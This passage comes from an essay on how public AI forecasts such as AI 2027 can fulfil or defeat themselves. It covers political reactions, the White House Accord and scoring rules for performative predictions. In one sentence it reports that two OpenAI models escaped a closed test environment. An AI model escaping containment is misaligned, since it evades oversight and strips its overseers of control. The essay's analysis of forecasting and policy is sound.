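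Its most important known reader is probably US Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for The New York Times (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). When Douthat mentioned a recent guest who had prophesied imminent doom from AI, meaning Kokotajlo, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

Reading it doesn't seem to have convinced Vance that AI would transform the economy within a few years. He expected AI to make most workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank tellers, and agreed that this was a relatively slow pace of change. His bigger worries included teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, and the collapse of cybersecurity. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and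 Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

Some readers of AI 2027 thought this answer showed that the scenario had backfired, since its plot features so much rivalry with China. Others were encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. The interview shows that Vance read the scenario, but not that it changed his mind. American officials had been worrying about competition with China for years, and Vance did not say what he had thought about a pause before he read it.

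Crowd forecasts might influence officials less visibly. On the website Metaculus, thousands of people estimate when AGI will arrive, and the site publishes a combined date. If, for example, a ministry moved a budget forward when that date moved and cited it as the reason, that would show the forecast had an effect. A quotation in a report would be much weaker evidence, because officials often add a supporting figure after making a decision.

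Crowd forecasts reach decision-makers partly through journalists. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) studied news citations of Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events. When a market's odds jumped by five percentage points, news articles over the next three days were about a third more likely than usual to cite them. This may not happen in technology markets, perhaps because reporters cover product launches directly and don't need the odds. The results don't show whether anyone acts on Metaculus's AI dates, because the study covered a different site and measured citations rather than decisions.

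### From a resignation to the White House Accord

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. According to Lichtenberg, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

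On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter discussed in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

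Coxon's warning may not have led to the auditors. Three weeks is a short time to negotiate an agreement between rival companies and a government, so the talks may have started before the resignation. The White House also had other reasons to act. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Voters were angry about data centres and electricity bills, and congressional elections were due in November.

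Two earlier warnings produced no comparable political response. The safety researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in two days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to public opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, which gave Coxon a much more receptive audience than Leike had.

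Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that the warning was right. The size of that audience may have depended on luck, such as which accounts shared the post first.

The earlier warnings failed, which suggests that a warning alone wasn't enough. Coxon's may still have been necessary, because public anger about electricity bills might never have led to safety audits without someone to connect the two. This fits Leicht's idea of short political opportunities rather well. Dated drafts of the Accord would be better evidence. If an August draft already required outside auditors, Coxon's warning cannot explain the requirement, although it might still have hastened the signing.

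### Why one forecast can push both ways

Forecasts like AI 2027 can excite investors by predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon, and can alarm legislators by warning that it is dangerous.

Even fear of AI's dangers can speed up its development. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that America couldn't simply slow down by itself, because China might take the lead, but that America would lose control of its AI if it raced at full speed. An official who hears this may remember only the warning about China. In AI 2027, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, an AI company deliberately frightens the president with demonstrations of what AI can do, then asks for help going faster.

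The forecast's net effect on the date depends heavily on when each reaction begins. The milestone that needs 1,000 times more computing power would arrive in 5.0 years without the forecast. Suppose the forecast excites investors, so that computing power multiplies by 5 each year until new laws cut that to 3. If the laws take effect after two years, the milestone arrives after 5.4 years, four to five months late. If they take effect after three years, it arrives after 4.9 years, about a month early.

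Even with the longer delay, AI would be ahead of its original path for the first three and a half years, so anyone who judged the forecast during that time would say that it had sped AI up.

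## How to score forecasters who influence the outcome

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If they really believe the chance is 70%, their expected score is 0.21. Announcing any other probability would raise their expected score, for example to 0.25 if they said 90%.

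Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters do best by stating their true beliefs. But this works only if the forecast can't affect the event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated that assumption in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

### How the Brier score goes wrong

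If a forecaster announces p and the true probability becomes R(p), the expected Brier score is R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p².

For the danger whose true probability is 0.6 − 0.5p, the expected score simplifies to 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p². Announcing 0.425 gives the best expected score, although only 0.4 stays correct once published. The incentive to announce 0.425 instead of 0.4 is small, since it improves the expected score only from 0.240 to 0.239.

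The problem is much worse for the AI milestone, whose true probability is 0.2 + 0.6p, so the expected score is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p². The self-consistent forecast of 0.5 gets the worst possible expected score, 0.25, while announcing either 0 or 1 gets the best, 0.20. An enthusiast who declares the milestone certain raises its probability to 0.8 and, on average, scores better than someone who gives the correct figure of 0.5.

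This happens because the expected score is the sum of two parts, (p − R)² and R(1 − R). The first measures the forecaster's error and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Weather forecasters can only reduce the first. But announcing that the milestone is certain adds 0.04 to the first part and cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.16. The Brier score therefore rewards forecasters for making the outcome more predictable, and rewards them equally for making the milestone nearly certain or nearly impossible. When the response curve is a straight line, an extreme forecast scores best if the true probability moves in the same direction as the forecast and by more than half as much.

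### Better scoring rules

One possible remedy is to punish forecasters for misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modelled a client who can audit an expert, for example by obtaining internal documents. The expected penalty grows with the gap between the probability the expert announces and the probability before the expert spoke.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, but that chance moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the expert announces. Under the Brier score, the expert gets the best expected score by announcing about 77%. An expected audit penalty of five times the squared gap between the announced figure and the original 70% would bring this down to 71%. In the two kinds of response that Chan studied, no finite penalty makes announcing the original probability exactly optimal under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless that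 probability is 0, 50% or 100%.

Chan proposes paying the expert a flat fee and relying entirely on the audit, so that the expert gains nothing by making the event more predictable. But the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, and Chan concedes that a false forecast may look just as plausible as an honest one. This is especially likely with AI timelines, where honest experts disagree widely.

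Oesterheld and colleagues looked for a better scoring rule instead. When the forecaster's best announcement is between 0 and 1, the error in that announcement equals the slope of the response curve multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is how much the forecaster gains as the event becomes more likely, divided by how sharply the rule penalizes inaccuracy. For the Brier score, the ratio is p − 0.5. For one family of exponential rules, it is 1/K, and the client can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large K.

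With K = 50, for example, the best forecast of the AI milestone would be 0.53 instead of 0 or 1, and the true probability would then be about 0.52. But the rule would penalize a small error about 4,000 times as heavily near a probability of two-thirds as near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues think it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They also proved that every rule with this guarantee has a similar problem.

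They also proved that no proper scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy when there are more than two possible outcomes. This matters for AI timeline forecasts, which usually spread their probability over many years. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 random response functions, the forecast that scored best under a version of the Brier score differed from the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. In a quarter of cases, the distance was more than 0.138. The response functions were artificial, so we can't use these figures to estimate how large the errors of real AI forecasters would be.

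All of these rules assume that forecasters have no other interest in what people do with their forecasts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of a banquet hall and so wants the mayor to expect rain. The mayor can restore the incentive to forecast honestly with payments that offset this interest, but has to know how much it is worth to the forecaster.

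AI forecasters can have much more at stake than their scores. Some may own shares in AI companies, while others want governments to regulate those companies. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published updates to its timelines and proposals for regulating AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. People who expect a disaster can reasonably propose ways to avoid it. But a forecaster who thinks that exaggerating might prevent human extinction won't be deterred by a bad Brier score.

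### What conditional forecasts can fix

Conditional forecasts avoid some of these problems. Suppose the risk is 0.6 without government action and 0.1 with it, and the government will act only if the announced risk reaches 0.5. Any single probability will then be wrong, because announcing 0.5 or more lowers the risk to 0.1, and announcing less leaves it at 0.6. But a forecaster can give both conditional figures, which stay correct whatever the government decides. This also separates the warning (0.6) from the prediction of what the government will do.

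Boeken and colleagues proved a general version of this. If we know only which things can influence which others, we can guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists only when the condition covers every route from the forecast to the outcome. They admit this assumption may be hard to justify in practice. With AI, "if governments adopt no new safeguards" is probably not enough, because a company might read the forecast and add safeguards. The condition would also need to specify what companies and investors do.

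Even with a well-chosen condition, a forecaster can sometimes score better by lying. In one example, traffic is harder to predict on Route A than on Route B, so a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on Route A. Everyone takes Route B, and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was wrong.

The same trick could be dangerous in AI policy. Suppose a major AI-assisted cyberattack has a 95% chance without a new law and 50% with it, and the government will choose whichever option has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster gets the law passed and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A dishonest one says the risk would be 99% with the law, so the government rejects the law. The dishonest forecaster then expects a score of about 0.05 for correctly predicting an attack that the law might have prevented.

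Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out this manipulation in general, and offered two remedies. The first is to pay forecasters according to how well the decision turns out, provided the client always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast. In the cyberattack case, the forecaster would lose money if the attack happened, and so would want the law to pass. The client can add a small bonus for accuracy if they know that the options differ by at least some minimum amount.

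The second remedy is to estimate how unpredictable the event was and subtract that from the score. Announcing that the milestone is certain would then carry an average penalty of 0.04, while announcing 0.5 would carry none. But the estimate requires at least two comparable outcomes for each action, and the first arrival of powerful AI will provide only one.

### What nobody can score

Neither remedy tests the forecast for the option that the government rejects. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 30% chance without mandatory testing and a 5% chance with it, and another says 90% and 5%. If the government requires testing, they will get the same score, even though the second forecaster's estimate of the risk without testing was three times as high.

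A decision-maker could solve this by choosing at random, with known odds, and giving more weight to the results of the rarer choice. This might work for small experiments on a website, but no government will decide at random whether to regulate AI. Comparing countries with different laws is more realistic, although the unprepared countries may benefit from precautions taken elsewhere, as with Y2K.

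Reassuring evidence can also distort the scores, if governments do nothing only when they have seen it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards is either 50% or 10%, and a forecaster thinks these equally likely. A forecast of 30% is right if something prevents governments from acting. But if officials find out the true figure and do nothing only when it is 10%, scorers will see what happens without safeguards only in the safer cases, and the forecast will look too high. Boeken and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome.

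Nobody can score a forecast of extinction if it comes true. If humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance will get a Brier score of 0.01, while someone who said 0% will get a perfect score, even if 10% was the right answer. The only way to test these forecasters is to ask them other questions that will be settled sooner.

### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

Kokotajlo and colleagues included concrete predictions in AI 2027 partly so that people could "evaluate years later who was right". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was their first attempt. They estimated how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario, and didn't use a Brier score because a scenario describes one path instead of giving probabilities. They concluded that the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

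This figure depends on how they averaged. Treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. One of the measures, how long a programming task AI can complete, was at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. The lower figure uses a curve that they originally published with an error.

Some of the predictions were also much easier for AI 2027 to influence than others:

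| Measure | Predicted | Actual | How publicity could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Very little in so short a time |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly, if readers bought more AI services |
| A $500 billion valuation for a leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 | Directly, if investors believed the scenario |

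The valuation was the easiest of these for an exciting forecast to raise, but it still came four months late. This is some evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect, although the valuation might have come even later without AI 2027.

The forecasters adjust the rest of the scenario to match the pace so far. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid advance from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment makes sense if they overestimated how fast AI would improve. It would be misleading if new laws had caused the delay, because the pace could change again as soon as the laws did. New laws are an unlikely explanation for the 2025 results, which came within nine months of publication, but they will become a more plausible one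 if governments respond to warnings like this scenario.

Other people can check the grades. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* lists evidence for and against each prediction, and what would change its status. The tracker uses the AI Futures Project's own grading as one of its reference points, so it isn't a completely separate check.

Scorers can also compare AI 2027 with other forecasts made at about the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey run by the AI Digest. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, so AI 2027's overestimate of the coding score was a common mistake. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

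Comparing forecasters' scores is unfair if one forecaster is much more influential than the others. An enthusiast who publicly gives the AI milestone an 80% chance raises its true probability to 68% and has an expected Brier score of 0.23. A rival who had privately written down 20%, which would have been the true probability if everyone had heard that the milestone was impossible, has a worse expected score of 0.45. A fairer contest would let the rival see the enthusiast's forecast first. Boeken and colleagues also mention a proposal by Rubi Hudson to make forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. If two equally well-informed rivals forecast the same event, making it more predictable helps both, so neither gains an advantage.

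### The Gallup prediction

AI 2027 also predicted that in October 2027, 20% of Americans would name AI as the most important problem facing the country. Gallup regularly asks this question. The scenario could make its own prediction come true by frightening enough people.

The scenario's readers couldn't do this alone. There are roughly 270 million American adults, so even if all of the nearly one million early visitors to the website had been American adults who went on to name AI, they would have added only about 0.4 percentage points. A larger effect would have to come through journalists and politicians. The same is true of the forecast that the scenario's fictional company would have a net approval rating of −35% in July 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues made because they expected the public to see AI as a plot to steal jobs.

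The result also depends on how the poll sorts answers. Gallup (2026) lets people answer in their own words, sorts the answers into categories, and counts more than one answer per person. From January to July 2026 it had no separate category for AI. The closest was "Advancement of computers/technology", which reached 1% in April and stayed below 0.5% in the other six months, far below the 20% predicted for 2027. Gallup might count an answer like "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment instead. In a sample of 1,200 people, one percentage point is about 12 people, so a few such decisions could change the result noticeably. All of these polls came before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September.

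Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) deals with part of this problem by combining the two categories. The crowd's estimate for January 2028 was 19.3% in August 2025 and 11.7% by July 2026. One reason users gave was that all technology issues together were still below 0.5%.

Metaculus set the question's "spot scoring time", when it takes a forecast for grading, at four days after the question opened in June 2025. Forecasters therefore had to anticipate more than two and a half years of publicity about AI, including the effects of forecasts like theirs. But an ordinary user has little reason to manipulate the answer. In a model of prediction markets, Oesterheld and colleagues found that prices settle close to a self-consistent forecast when each trader has little weight. Metaculus isn't a market, but each of its users can also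 barely move the combined estimate.

Questions that resolve sooner leave people less time to react. The Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* covered only the end of 2025, and the estimate was 1.15%. Epidemiologists in Germany and Poland made short-range COVID-19 forecasts so that new restrictions would not have time to affect the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also asks its experts some questions that resolve within a few years. Such questions help show who understands current AI, but someone who predicts next year's test scores well may still be wrong about a catastrophe in 2040.

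Organisers could also randomly select some forecasts to seal until the questions resolve, and score only those. A sealed forecast can't influence anybody, so the Brier score would work properly again. This would measure forecasters' skill without discouraging them from publishing warnings, although it wouldn't grade the warnings.

### What to record at publication

Much of the later argument about a public forecast is avoidable if the forecaster writes down three things on the day it appears:

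- The response they expect, such as an 80% chance that Congress will require outside testing of AI models by the end of 2028. They should also say whether their headline figure includes the effect of publishing it.
- The conditions attached to each probability, in enough detail for a stranger to tell whether they were met. These should cover companies and investors as well as governments. The forecaster should also say whether "if governments do nothing" means that something prevents them from acting or that they choose not to.
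- The indicators that people should check before the final outcome, including the data source, the categories and the method of averaging. At least some should be hard for publicity to move, such as scores on a fixed test.

If Congress requires testing and no catastrophe follows, a reader in 2035 could check whether the forecaster had expected the law and whether models behaved dangerously in tests less often after companies had to comply.
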